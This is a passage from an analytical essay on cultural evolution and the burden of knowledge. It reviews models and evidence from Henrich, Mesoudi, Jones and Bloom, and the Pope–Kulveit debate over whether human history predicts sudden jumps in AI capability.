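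Some of that benefit may come from extra work. A group of four puts in 100 person-minutes and a pair only 50, so the larger group would have an advantage even if its members gained nothing else from one another. Derex and colleagues discuss this problem. Giving a lone participant four times as long doesn't fully solve it, because that person gets more practice and may get bored, while group members waste time duplicating discoveries. The extra work is a real benefit for knowledge growth, but a less interesting one than recombination.

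But in at least one experiment, seeing more people's work did not help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distance improved over the generations when they saw one plane but not when they saw two or four, even though the larger groups had better planes available to copy. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra planes may have overloaded participants' working memory. The improvement with one plane was about the same as among people who worked alone, so individual trial and error probably accounted for much of that improvement.

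Seeing everyone's work can also make a group settle on one solution too early. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes a study by Derex and Robert Boyd in which groups looked for the best mixture of ingredients for a virtual remedy. Small, partially connected groups kept a wider range of solutions and were better at finding new combinations than fully connected groups. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that there is an optimal amount of connection, but they think real societies are still well below it, because most people are connected to only a tiny fraction of everyone else.

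### Toolkits on Pacific islands

A laboratory task lasts minutes or hours, so anthropologists have also compared whole societies. Islands are convenient because the sea gives each population a clear boundary, and researchers can estimate how much contact the islanders had with others. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact. They chose marine tools because the islands have similar marine ecosystems, so differences in tools are less likely to reflect differences in prey.

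They counted the tools and scored each by its number of working parts. In a newspaper column about the study, Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which scores 1, and a baited bamboo crab trap, which scores 16. Larger populations had more tools, and their tools were more complex on average. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had several times as many tools as one of the other groups, and its tools were about twice as complex.

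Ten societies is a small sample, and other studies have had mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports the same relationship among small-scale farmers and herders, after allowing for the risk of food shortages. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only the two studies above supported population size as an explanation. Four of the others found that complexity was related only to measures of environmental risk.

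Even the two positive results have another possible explanation. Larger societies tend to have more specialists, and a full-time canoe builder gets more practice than someone who builds one occasionally. Neither study controlled for specialisation. It would still let knowledge grow without better minds, but through the division of labour instead of a larger pool of people to copy.

### Tasmania

Henrich developed his model to explain an apparent loss of technology in Tasmania. People arrived there about 34,000 years ago, probably on foot across a land bridge from Australia. Rising seas cut the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans reached the island some ten thousand years later, the Tasmanians' entire toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of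 net.

The archaeological record suggests that some of the difference came from loss. At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from sites across the island at about the same time, although Henrich mentions a rival view that these bones had only ever come from the stomachs of seals. Meanwhile, stone tools improved slightly.

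Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 effective learners. He started from 4,000 people, left out children and the elderly, and assumed that men and women learned different skills. In the table above, a group of 800 slowly improves a skill with α = 7 and slowly loses one with α = 8, so the same population could refine its stone tools while losing something harder to make. A gifted Tasmanian might have reinvented a lost tool, but the next generation would have lost it again through poor copying.

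He also considered whether the Tasmanians had stopped needing the missing tools because their climate was cool and maritime. The people of Tierra del Fuego, much closer to the Antarctic, hunted similar animals with bows, seal nets and barbed spears, wore sewn capes and paddled bark canoes. They had kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen and colleagues reply that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After they gave up bone points, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull through the water while swimming.

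If bone points were among the easier things to make, Henrich's model predicts that the Tasmanians would have kept them while losing the baskets. The example is hard to defend without evidence that bone points were harder to make than they look, or that the Tasmanians also lost more difficult skills.

### The argument over how people learn

Vaesen and colleagues objected more generally to the model's assumption that all learners copy the most skilled person. Several ethnographic studies suggest that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations, there is no link between population size and skill if everyone copies only a parent, or if everyone copies the most common behaviour. If people copy at random, the link appears only within a certain range of population sizes.

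They also objected to the assumption that a group which gets worse at a difficult skill will switch to an easier one. Suppose a disease kills some members of a group that fishes with nets, and the catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90. The survivors have fewer people to feed, so they may keep using nets as before. They could also practise more, trade more, or eat something else.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If learners copy the most skilled person in a proportion p of cases and a parent in the rest, the equation becomes

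Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Learning mostly from parents slows the change, but the threshold stays at 616 as long as p is above zero. The simulations by Vaesen and colleagues cover only the case p = 0. Henrich and colleagues also argue that the ethnographic studies show people learning first from their parents and later from anyone who is visibly better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

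Henrich and colleagues say the negative tests used census figures for people who had a lot of contact with their neighbours, so they did not measure the N in the model. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless somebody measures contact independently, a supporter can explain away any small group with a complex toolkit by saying it must have had well-connected neighbours.

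They set the Tasmanian evidence aside for a separate paper, arguing that little in the theory depends on a single case. That is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it leaves Tasmania as weak evidence for it.

Researchers also disagree about what complexity is. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) replaced the usual definitions with one from Herbert Simon, which depends on how the parts of a thing rely on one another. Under this definition, population size mattered much less. They did not think the available evidence could settle which definition is right.

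Henrich's side has the stronger argument on the objection about learning from parents, which hardly applies to science anyway. Mathematics students learn calculus less from their parents than from books that collect some of the best work available, and researchers can read the results of people they have never met. The objection about complexity may matter more for science, because many modern results depend closely on other results.

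### What this would mean for AI loops

On the collective-brain view, even if each system in an AI loop thought no better than the last, that would not limit what the loop eventually discovers. In Henrich's model, a developer who cannot change α or β can still change N, the number of learners. The same learners can lose a skill in a group of 300 but improve it in a group of 3,000.

Taken literally, the model implies that once N is above the threshold, skill rises by the same amount in every generation forever. This result depends on α staying constant as skill improves. If better techniques are also harder to copy, α will rise until progress stops. With β = 1, a group of 3,000 can offset a copying loss of up to about 8.6, and a group of 30,000 can offset one of up to about 10.9. Adding learners therefore raises the limit, but each further increase of the same size requires more additional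 learners than the last.

Variation among the learners also matters. A developer can run 3,000 copies of one AI system, but copies that tend to make the same mistakes have a small β. If α stays at 7 and β falls from 1 to 0.5, the threshold rises from about 616 learners to about 675,000. Copying a system's parameters exactly loses nothing, which humans cannot match, but it also creates no variation, so the variation has to come from the search.

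Someone or something also has to identify the best result. In the model, everyone easily recognises the most skilled person, but real groups need help. *What makes us smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) gives much of the credit for this help to political, legal and scientific institutions, which can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". Without something similar, a large number of AI systems might produce many answers but not identify the best ones.

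AlphaGo Zero's loop stopped once its network could learn no more from its own search. The limit of one learner seems to have set the limit of the loop, probably because everything the program had learned had to fit into a single network. Human knowledge, by contrast, is spread over millions of people and their libraries, and no mathematician has to absorb all of mathematics before anyone can prove another theorem. A fixed limit on one mind therefore need not limit the loop if the loop can divide its knowledge among many learners or store it outside them.

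### Discoveries that seem to need one person

The hardest cases for this view are discoveries that seem to have needed one exceptional thinker. Muthukrishna and Henrich raise this problem themselves, noting that of the millions of people in Europe, only Newton and Leibniz discovered calculus.

The main evidence for this view is that many discoveries have more than one discoverer. If Newton had died young, we would still have calculus from Leibniz. But Leibniz was exceptional too. Simultaneous discovery shows that a particular genius was replaceable, but it is much weaker evidence that an ordinary mathematician would have done just as well.

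Albert Einstein's case raises the same problem. His work at a patent office included evaluating devices for synchronising time, and Muthukrishna and Henrich note that such devices later appeared in his thought experiments. This suggests that relativity drew partly on what he saw at work, but other patent examiners presumably saw similar applications and did not produce the theory.

Euler's solution of the Basel problem is harder to explain by exposure alone. European mathematicians had known the power series for the sine since the seventeenth century, and they knew how to factorise a polynomial. Both ingredients were available for decades to the mathematicians who had failed, Leibniz among them, before Euler combined them. His solution was in a sense recombination, but so is almost any discovery, so calling it that does not explain why Euler succeeded where others had not.

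Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a correlation of only 0.20 between IQ and measures of creativity, and say that intelligence is at best necessary for creativity, not sufficient. A few discoveries could still require very unusual ability even if the correlation is weak across the whole population. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that individual differences depend heavily on what people have learned from others, not that these differences are unimportant.

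Henrich's equation needs somebody in each generation to do much better than average, but it works the same way whether that person is lucky or talented. Henrich writes about lucky guesses and occasional experiments, while Vaesen and colleagues describe the same mechanism as a population's ability to produce gifted individuals. A larger population will contain more of both, so we cannot use evidence that population size matters to decide which explanation is right.

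The collective-brain view is compatible with large differences in ability. Knowledge can grow without better minds as long as the range of human ability stays roughly the same from one century to the next and a large population includes a few people near the top of that range. Euler had to be exceptional to find his results, but students can learn them without being exceptional themselves.

People differ from one another throughout their lives, whereas copies of one AI system differ mainly in what they happen to try. If some discoveries need a rare mind, a human population can wait for one to be born, but running more copies of the same system won't produce one. The copies would have to make those discoveries by luck or in smaller steps, unless developers train systems that think differently from one another.

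## The case that the cost of learning limits growth

A large, well-connected population helps only if its members can learn enough to add something. Newton wrote in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Benjamin Jones (2008) replies in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that one must "first climb up their backs". Jones's *burden of knowledge* thesis is that this learning gets harder with every generation.

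Knowledge, unlike a machine, cannot be bought ready-made, and people absorb it slowly. Inventors who have more to learn can either study for longer, which leaves them fewer years in which to invent, or study a narrower field, which means they need colleagues who know the rest. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and by one account he was probably the only person in the world who did.

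### Evidence from patents

Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. The patents give inventors' names and addresses but not their ages, so he wrote a program to look people up on a public website of birthdays. The program found a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors whose zip codes he had. He acknowledges that the matched inventors are not a random sample.

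| Measure | Trend | Technical fields with the same trend |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999 | 36 of 36 |
| Age at first invention | Up 0.66 years a decade | 29 of 36 |
| Specialisation | Up about 6% a decade | 34 of 36 |

Specialisation was the hardest of these to measure. Jones used the probability that an inventor would switch technical fields between consecutive patents, assuming that specialists find it harder to switch. He counted only people who invented alone, because a specialist who works in teams can have patents in many fields.

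Inventors are also more likely to change fields after a long gap between patents, but the data end in 1999, so they can't show a long gap that began in 1997. Without a correction, inventors would seem to become more specialised towards the end of the data even if they hadn't. Jones therefore used only pairs of patents applied for within three years of each other, and stopped the series in 1993. The trend remained, but it describes only people who invent fairly often.

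### Why inventors in different fields start at the same age

Jones found almost no difference between fields in the average age at first invention, though one might expect drug inventors to start later than furniture inventors. The average was about 29 in 31 of the 36 fields. The lowest average was 28.8, and the highest, 31.1, came from a field with only 12 observations.

The fields differed much more in team size. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Jones also estimated how much earlier knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with higher counts had larger teams, and their solo inventors were less likely to change fields afterwards. Among the patents with the highest counts, an increase of one standard deviation went with about one extra team member. The same increase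 went with a rise of at most 0.1 years in the age at first invention.

Jones's explanation starts from a formula for the cost of an education:

E = (b × D)^ε

Here D is the *depth* of a field, meaning how much knowledge underlies it, and b is the *breadth* of the inventor's training, meaning the share of that knowledge the inventor learns. Their product, bD, is the amount learned. The positive exponent ε determines how quickly the cost rises with that amount. If ε is 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much.

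The formula by itself allows people in deep fields to study for longer. They don't in Jones's model, for the following reasons:

1. People choose their field. Other things equal, they prefer one that takes less study or offers better opportunities.
2. As a field fills up, inventors duplicate one another's work and each of them earns less. People keep choosing other fields until lifetime income is the same everywhere.
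3. The best choice for an inventor is always to spend the same fraction of lifetime income on education. Since incomes are equal, so is E.
4. If E is equal, then b × D is equal as well. Inventors in a field that is twice as deep learn half as large a share of it.

Suppose a field has a depth of 4 units of knowledge and each inventor learns two of them, so two people can cover the field. In a field with a depth of 8, inventors who also learn two units each cover only a quarter of it, so a team needs four people. Inventors in both fields finish their education at the same age.

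The third step depends on the equations Jones chose, which make people cut their breadth by exactly enough to offset the extra depth. With other equations, people in deep fields might study somewhat longer as well as more narrowly. So it matters whether Jones predicted equal education across fields or fitted the model to it afterwards. His 2005 working paper of the same title presents it as a surprising prediction that the data confirmed. The later version presents the data first, then offers the model as an explanation. Neither version shows how much the data influenced the model.

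There is also a reason to be cautious about the figure of 29. The patent records begin in 1975, so they may omit an older inventor's first patent. To avoid this problem, Jones included only people who first appeared after 1985 and were between 25 and 35 at the time. The average for that group has to fall between 25 and 35, so a field in which many people start at 38 would look more like other fields than it is. Jones reports that the result holds for other age ranges, but any range this narrow will hide some of the difference.

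### Prize-winning work comes later

Patents mostly cover ordinary inventions, but Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, studies the most celebrated work, using 547 Nobel Prize winners and 286 inventors from almanacs of technology. Their average age when they did the work rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or about eight years after adjusting for changes in the mix of fields and countries.

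Some of this happened because the population got older. If there are more 50-year-old scientists, more discoveries will come from 50-year-olds even if nobody's career has changed. Jones used American census data to separate this effect from changes in when people do their best work. He attributed about three of the eight years to the ageing population and the other five to people doing their best work later, almost entirely because they started later. He estimates that leading American innovators became active in research at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. He found no matching increase in what they produced after middle age.

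Longer training seems to be a large part of the reason. The age at which Nobel winners finished their highest degree rose by about four years over the century. Jones used the world wars to check whether people could have skipped some of that training. Future winners who were between their first degree and their doctorate when a war began finished the doctorate about two years later than winners who reached that stage in other years, so they seem to have made up the lost time. Their prize-winning work also came two to three years later in the case of the Second World War, but Jones found little such delay for the First. This is good evidence that scientists need their training, but it doesn't show whether the amount they need has grown.

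Physics was an exception for part of the century. The ages at which physicists took their doctorates and did their prize-winning work fell until the late 1920s, then rose. The low point coincides with the establishment of quantum mechanics. While the old theory was failing and there was still little of the new one to learn, a young physicist could reach the frontier quickly. Paul Dirac and Albert Einstein both made major contributions at 26, which only 7% of Jones's sample had done by that age. Jones infers from the rising ages elsewhere that revolutions of the kind Kuhn described must be rare.

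### Does longer training mean there is more to learn?

Jones considers whether people study for longer because they live longer or because they need more qualifications to win grants, and gives evidence against both explanations. Life expectancy at age ten was already above 60 in 1900, and few people make great discoveries after 60, so extra years of life should not have had much effect on how long people chose to study. Prize-winning economists also became older, although they have had little need for large grants.

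People might also study for longer because they are richer. In Jones's model, education grows with income, even in a field that has stopped getting deeper. The age trend therefore can't establish the burden of knowledge without the trend in specialisation. If people learn more and still cover a smaller share of their field, the field must have grown. For example, with ε equal to 1, if education increases by 20% and depth by 50%, breadth falls to 1.2/1.5, or 80% of what it was.

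This is a good argument, but people might also specialise because cheaper travel, telephones and email have made it easier to work with somebody who has the missing skill. An inventor who could learn the whole field might therefore decide not to. Jones's model leaves out the difficulty of forming a team, so it can't account for teams becoming easier to form. Patents with more earlier work behind them do have larger teams, which supports his explanation, since easier communication should affect all fields. Even so, some of the trend over time could have come from easier collaboration.

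Westover raised similar concerns about the work on great inventions in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation*, a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He questions how well Jones's measures capture what they are meant to, whether something else caused the trend, and how far the findings generalise. He concludes that the burden of knowledge is a compelling partial explanation.

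Jones claims to explain only part of the fall in output per researcher. He calculates that a typical research worker in recent times adds about 30% as much to productivity growth as one did in 1900. Later starts reduce an innovator's expected lifetime output by about 30%, which he describes as nearly half of the decline. He gets this share by dividing the 30-point loss from late starts by the total decline of 70 points. But the effects of separate causes multiply. Late starts reduce output to 70% of its old level, so other causes must reduce it to about 43% of that to reach 30%. By this measure, the other causes matter more, and narrower training could be one of them.

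### A ceiling on knowledge

If the burden keeps growing, it could eventually stop progress altogether. Mesoudi showed how by changing one assumption in Henrich's model. Henrich kept the copying loss α fixed, whereas Mesoudi makes the loss proportional to how much there is to copy:

Δz̄ = −αz̄ + β(0.577 + ln N)

The second term, the gain from copying the best of N people, is the same as before and doesn't depend on how much people already know. The loss does, so it eventually catches up. Setting the change to zero gives the level at which that happens:

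z* = β(0.577 + ln N)/α

With α = 0.1, β = 1 and 1,000 learners, the gain is about 7.5 in every generation. At a skill level of 20, the group loses 2, so its skill rises by 5.5. At 50, it loses 5 and rises by only 2.5. At about 75, knowledge stops growing because each generation's gain only replaces what it failed to copy.

| Case | Learners | α | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.1 | about 75 |
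| Ten times the people | 10,000 | 0.1 | about 98 |
| Half the copying loss | 1,000 | 0.05 | about 150 |

Better teaching raises the ceiling much more than adding people does. To reach a ceiling of 150 without better teaching, the group would need about 1.8 million learners instead of 1,000. This is because the ceiling still grows only with the logarithm of population, but is inversely proportional to the copying loss. If the model is even roughly right, Olah and Carter's complaint that nobody pays researchers to write good explanations is more serious than it sounds.

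Better teaching raises the limit on growth but doesn't remove it. A group that halves its losses starts growing again, then stops at 150. To keep growing at a steady rate, it would have to halve α every time its knowledge doubled. Teachers have managed something like this with the area under a curve, where one theorem replaced a collection of separate arguments, but it isn't obvious that they can do it every time.

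The ceiling also depends on Mesoudi's assumption that the loss keeps rising in proportion to knowledge. If the loss levelled off below 7.5 in the example, the group would keep improving indefinitely. Losses might level off in subjects like chemistry, where students can skip much of the older work. The assumption is more plausible in mathematics, where students usually can't.

### Running out of time to learn

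Mesoudi points out that a single number for skill can't represent ideas that depend on one another. James Watt, for example, developed his steam engine by modifying Newcomen's. Mesoudi therefore built a second model in which each simulated person learns a sequence of ideas and can't learn one without knowing those before it.

Each person has a fixed amount of effort to spend in a lifetime. They first copy ideas from the previous generation, and each idea takes effort to copy. If they have any effort left, they try to invent the next idea in the sequence. That idea has 100 possible versions. About half are useless, most of the others are only slightly useful, and a few are very good. People pick one at random. The attempt takes more effort than copying an idea, and that effort is spent whether or not the attempt works.

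If λ is the lifetime budget, c_s the cost of copying an idea and c_i the cost of an attempt to invent one, the longest sequence a person can master is about

(λ − c_i)/c_s

In one set of simulations, the budget was 1,000 units. Copying an idea used 5 units and trying to invent one used 10. The formula gives 198 ideas. Copying them all uses 990 units, which leaves 10, enough for one attempt at a new idea.

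Making invention cheaper hardly helps at that point. If an attempt cost 5 instead of 10, the limit would rise from 198 to 199. If copying cost 2.5 instead of 5, it would rise to 396. People near the ceiling spend nearly all their time learning, so a tool that helps them invent saves them very little. (Cheaper invention can still make progress faster before people reach the ceiling.)

Adding people also stops helping at some point. When people could copy the best version of each idea from anyone, larger populations reached a higher level, but only up to about 100 members. By that size, a population had probably found the best version of every idea. Adding more people could not raise the level further, because the limit comes from how much one person can learn in a lifetime. In Henrich's model, by contrast, extra learners always add something, however little.

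People in the model also did best when they copied the best version of each idea separately. They did less well when they copied everything from the most successful person, because successful people have bad ideas too. Mesoudi mentions Newton's work on alchemy and pangenesis, Darwin's mistaken theory of heredity, as ideas that might have spread this way. In the model, nobody can replace a poor idea once others have built on it. Real scientists can, so the damage may be less permanent in practice.

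Mesoudi then let accumulated knowledge reduce the effort needed to learn and invent. At first, copying an idea took 100 units of effort and attempting to invent one took 200, with the same budget of 1,000, so a person could master only about 8 ideas. Progress was slow at first, then accelerated, then levelled off because Mesoudi did not let either amount of effort fall below 1. At that minimum, the formula gives about 999 ideas.

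So reducing the cost of learning can raise the limit more than a hundredfold. A limit remains because Mesoudi imposed a minimum cost to keep knowledge from growing forever. A minimum is reasonable for people, who need some time to learn a theorem however well somebody explains it. Whether an AI system has a similar minimum depends on how it learns.

The model also leaves out specialisation. It has a single line of development, which Mesoudi lists as a limitation, and everyone has to learn it from the beginning. Jones's inventors respond to the same pressure by dividing the work, so a team can know far more than any member could learn. This makes a complete stop much less likely, but each person contributes less, so progress continues only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

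### Knowledge that frees up time

In *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, André and Baumard (2020) explain Mesoudi's result with a story by Dino Buzzati, in which Gustave Eiffel's workers decide to keep building his tower higher without limit. The workers climb up every morning and down every evening, until the climb takes the whole working day and leaves no time to build. André and Baumard then ask what would happen if the workers installed a lift.

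They treat knowledge as a form of capital, which people spend time and resources to acquire and which makes them more productive. In their first model, knowledge does not affect how much people produce, and it reaches a ceiling, as Buzzati's tower does. When knowledge does make people more productive, they have more time and resources for learning and inventing. Growth can then continue for longer, sometimes without limit, and can speed up.

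Knowledge can also help people learn an unrelated subject. Better farming, for example, can allow a society to support people who spend their twenties studying mathematics. In Mesoudi's terms, better farming increases λ. The division of labour also eases the limit, because people can benefit from knowledge without each having to learn all of it.

André and Baumard disagree with the collective-brain view about the importance of population. If nobody in a population has the time to get past what is already known, adding more people in the same position will not help. They think this helps explain why the industrial revolution began in relatively small, rich countries rather than in the poorer ones with the most people. It might also explain why unrelated subjects often flourish or decline in the same period, since they all depend on how much time and money people can spare.

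Rich societies have put much more time into education, with more people studying for longer, which gives this view some support. But wealth didn't let people reach the frontier any sooner. Jones's innovators lived in some of the richest countries of the twentieth century, and they still started their careers eight years later at the end of the century than at the beginning.

### Are good ideas running out?

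Discoveries may also take more effort because researchers find the easy ones first, an effect economists call *fishing out*. In that case, progress would slow even if everyone could learn existing knowledge instantly.

Bloom, Jones (Charles, not Benjamin) and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, supply the best-known evidence that research has become less productive. They treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. For many products, firms and industries, they found that the number of researchers was rising quickly while the growth per researcher was falling. In their main example, computer chips, keeping up the usual rate of doubling in chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

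The pattern extends beyond chips. *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a Stanford press release about an earlier version of the study, reports that research productivity fell in more than 85% of the publicly traded firms examined, and by about 10% a year on average. For the United States as a whole, Relihan, writing for MIT Sloan, reports that research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate. At that pace, it would be about 200 times as large after a century. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund found the same pattern outside the United States. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews this and other work and finds that each improvement takes more and more effort in a variety of fields.

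The firm-level figures are the least convincing part because they measure research results by growth in a firm's sales, market value, employment or revenue per worker. Any of these can fall because a competitor has done well, even if the firm's researchers are finding as many ideas as ever.

It is also unclear what should count as one idea. Bloom and colleagues count every doubling of chip density as the same amount of progress, but each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before. After forty years of doubling every two years, a chip has about a million times as many transistors as the first ones did. If we count transistors added, today's researchers are far more productive than their predecessors. Percentages are the right measure for judging whether economic growth will continue at its present rate, but they are less useful for judging whether researchers have become worse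 at finding things.

Even if we accept that productivity has fallen, the fall does not tell us why. Jones includes both explanations in his model and shows that they affect growth in the same way. In simplified notation, his equation for the growth rate of productivity is

g = (1 − σ)n/(1 − χ + B)

where n is population growth and σ measures how much inventors duplicate one another's work. B measures how much narrower training reduces their output, and χ is negative if ideas are running out. Take n = 1% and σ = 0.2. If ideas are running out (χ = −1) and training has no effect (B = 0), productivity grows at 0.4% a year. If ideas are not running out (χ = 0) but narrower training is holding people back (B = 1), it also grows at 0.4% a year. In both cases, growth stops if the population stops growing.

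The two explanations make different predictions about inventors' careers. If the only problem were that the easy discoveries are gone, inventors would have no particular reason to narrow their expertise as they study for longer. The age and specialisation trends are therefore better evidence for Jones's view than any figure for output per researcher. But they don't rule out fishing out, and Jones accepts that both could be happening at once.

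A separate debate is whether new research has become less *disruptive*, meaning less likely to replace the work it builds on. The usual measure is based on citations. Suppose that 30 later papers cite a paper and none of its references, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only its references. Its score is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10 + 60), or 0.2. A score of 1 means that later papers cite the new paper but never its references. Some researchers have reported a long decline in the average scores of papers and patents, but others think that much of it comes from the way databases record citations.

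In the example, if the database has lost the paper's reference list, the 60 papers drop out of the calculation and the 10 move into the first group. The score becomes 40/40, or 1, the most disruptive score possible. If older papers are more likely to have missing references, average scores will fall over time even if science hasn't changed. Longer reference lists also tend to lower a paper's score, because they give later authors more chances to cite one of its sources.

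A real decline would still fit either explanation. Researchers might rarely overturn a field because they know only a small part of it, or because the field is mostly right and there is less left to overturn. Better textbooks would help much more in the first case than in the second. An AI system that could absorb a whole field in one training run would avoid the burden of knowledge, but it would still have to search for discoveries in a field where people had already made the easy ones.

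## The case that human history is a poor guide to AI training

Applying the collective-brain view or the burden of knowledge to an AI loop assumes that the loop is a new case of something people have already been through. Two writers give reasons to doubt this. The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that people made a sudden gain from culture that AI systems can't repeat, and that human history therefore makes AI progress look more explosive than it should. Toby Ord describes how repeated search and distillation might improve the learner itself, which the human loop supposedly never did. If he is right, human history instead makes the AI loop look weaker than it is.

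### A gain that came only once

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to an argument by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares had suggested that an AI system's abilities might suddenly grow and spread to many new subjects, while the methods that had kept its behaviour safe stopped working (a *sharp left turn*). Human evolution was supposed to be an example. Natural selection shaped brains over millions of years, and then people built a technological civilisation in almost no time by evolutionary standards.

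Pope explains the human jump by what happens to learning at death. An animal learns throughout its life, but on his account its death wipes out everything it has learned. The next generation inherits only a slight change in which genes are common. People also pass on part of what they have learned, which Pope calls "a kind of knowledge distillation", because each generation gives the next one better material to learn from. He estimates the difference this makes as follows:

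1. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. One brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation.
2. Natural selection makes one update to the species in the same time.
3. Suppose only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture. That still leaves the equivalent of about 120,000 updates.
4. Culture therefore accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution does.

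The guess of one part in 10,000 hardly matters, because culture would still be about 1,200 times as fast as evolution if only one part in a million survived. Treating one brain update as equal to one step of evolution is harder to defend. Pope thinks the brain update probably carries more information. But much of what a brain learns, such as where someone left their keys, is no use to anyone else, and millions of people learn the same things separately. If a brain update were worth only a thousandth of an evolutionary one, culture would still be about 120 times as fast. The estimate is good evidence that culture was much faster than evolution, but the number itself deserves little weight.

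Pope then argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to recover. To copy evolution, a developer would have to divide the computing budget among millions of tiny models, delete each one after training, and keep only a small change to the design. Developers instead put most of their computation into one large training run.

AI developers usually start each new model from scratch, but this wastes relatively little, because each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If every run used ten times as much as the last, all the earlier runs together would come to 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + …, or about 11% of the newest one. If every run only doubled the last, they would come to almost 100%, and recycling them perfectly would be like doubling the budget, which is still nowhere near a factor of a billion.

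He compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers know why the cars explode and don't use landmines, so they can learn nothing about their own cars from this company's record.

Pope's view of human history is close to premise 2, the claim that science never improved individual minds. He says that evolution changed the brain's architecture very little while culture was advancing rapidly, and that people became capable of so much because their "training data" got broader and better. But he rejects the inference from this history to AI.

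### Did other animals lose everything they learned?

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, thought Pope's account of evolution was speculative at best. Animals pass things on through many channels besides their genes. The young imitate their parents, mothers pass on microbes and hormonal signals, and beavers leave dams for later beavers to use. Since so many of these channels had already evolved, it would be surprising if a huge gain from using them more had remained available until humans appeared.

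Kulveit's main example is the *mirror neuron*, a brain cell that responds both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain do this for hand actions. Kulveit thinks a young monkey could use them to copy much of its parents' behaviour. This assumes the neurons are there for imitation, which their response alone doesn't establish.

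Pope replied that other animals' channels already carried as much learning as they could, so the amount passed on didn't grow over generations as it did in humans. If each generation of monkeys can pass on at most 10 units of learning, the second and hundredth generations both start 10 units ahead of where their genes alone would put them. If each human generation passes on everything it received plus one more unit, the hundredth generation starts 99 units ahead.

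Kulveit didn't accept that the channels were full. He thought monkeys could copy far more than they do, but don't because the extra learning wouldn't be worth the effort. In that case, something else must have changed in humans. He considered symbolic language a likely candidate and compared it to plugging modems into an old telephone line, so that the same wires suddenly carry much more. If culture began with a discovery of that kind, AI systems might be one discovery away from a similar jump, however efficiently developers train them.

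Pope accepted that the unused learning was only one of the conditions for the human jump. This concession is sensible but weakens his argument, because he needs to know what caused the jump before he can say that AI development lacks it. A commenter on Pope's post pointed out that farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups that already had culture. Learning had stopped going to waste long before then, so that change can't explain this second jump. Henrich's model offers one explanation, which is that farming supported larger populations, but this mechanism is different from Pope's.

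Kulveit also questioned the claim about machines. In 2023, GPT-4 did not retain what a user had explained to it once the user opened a new chat, whereas a person would have remembered. This closely resembles Pope's description of animals, except that the learning was lost at the end of a conversation rather than at death. Developers can train later models on records of conversations, so the loss need not be total. But Pope's comparison is about the computation used in training, and it leaves out what a model learns during use. If that learning is valuable, a good way of keeping it could produce the kind of jump he considers implausible.

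### Whether a jump is still evidence once someone has explained it

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected to the conclusion Pope drew from his explanation. He argued that if people had gained their abilities slowly and steadily over millions of years, it would seem crazy not to change our expectations about AI at all, so the sudden jump that did happen must also be evidence. He objected to the hubcap example on similar grounds. If a company that used landmines as hubcaps had dominated the car market, we would have learned something about how far to trust companies to build safe things.

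Pope's reply was about probabilities. Suppose we begin with a 20% belief in some general tendency that makes learning systems jump, and suppose this tendency would have made the human jump certain. How much the human case should change our minds depends on how likely the jump would have been without any such tendency:

| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Belief in the tendency after seeing the jump |
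|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 100% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 22% |
| Near 100% | 20%, as before |

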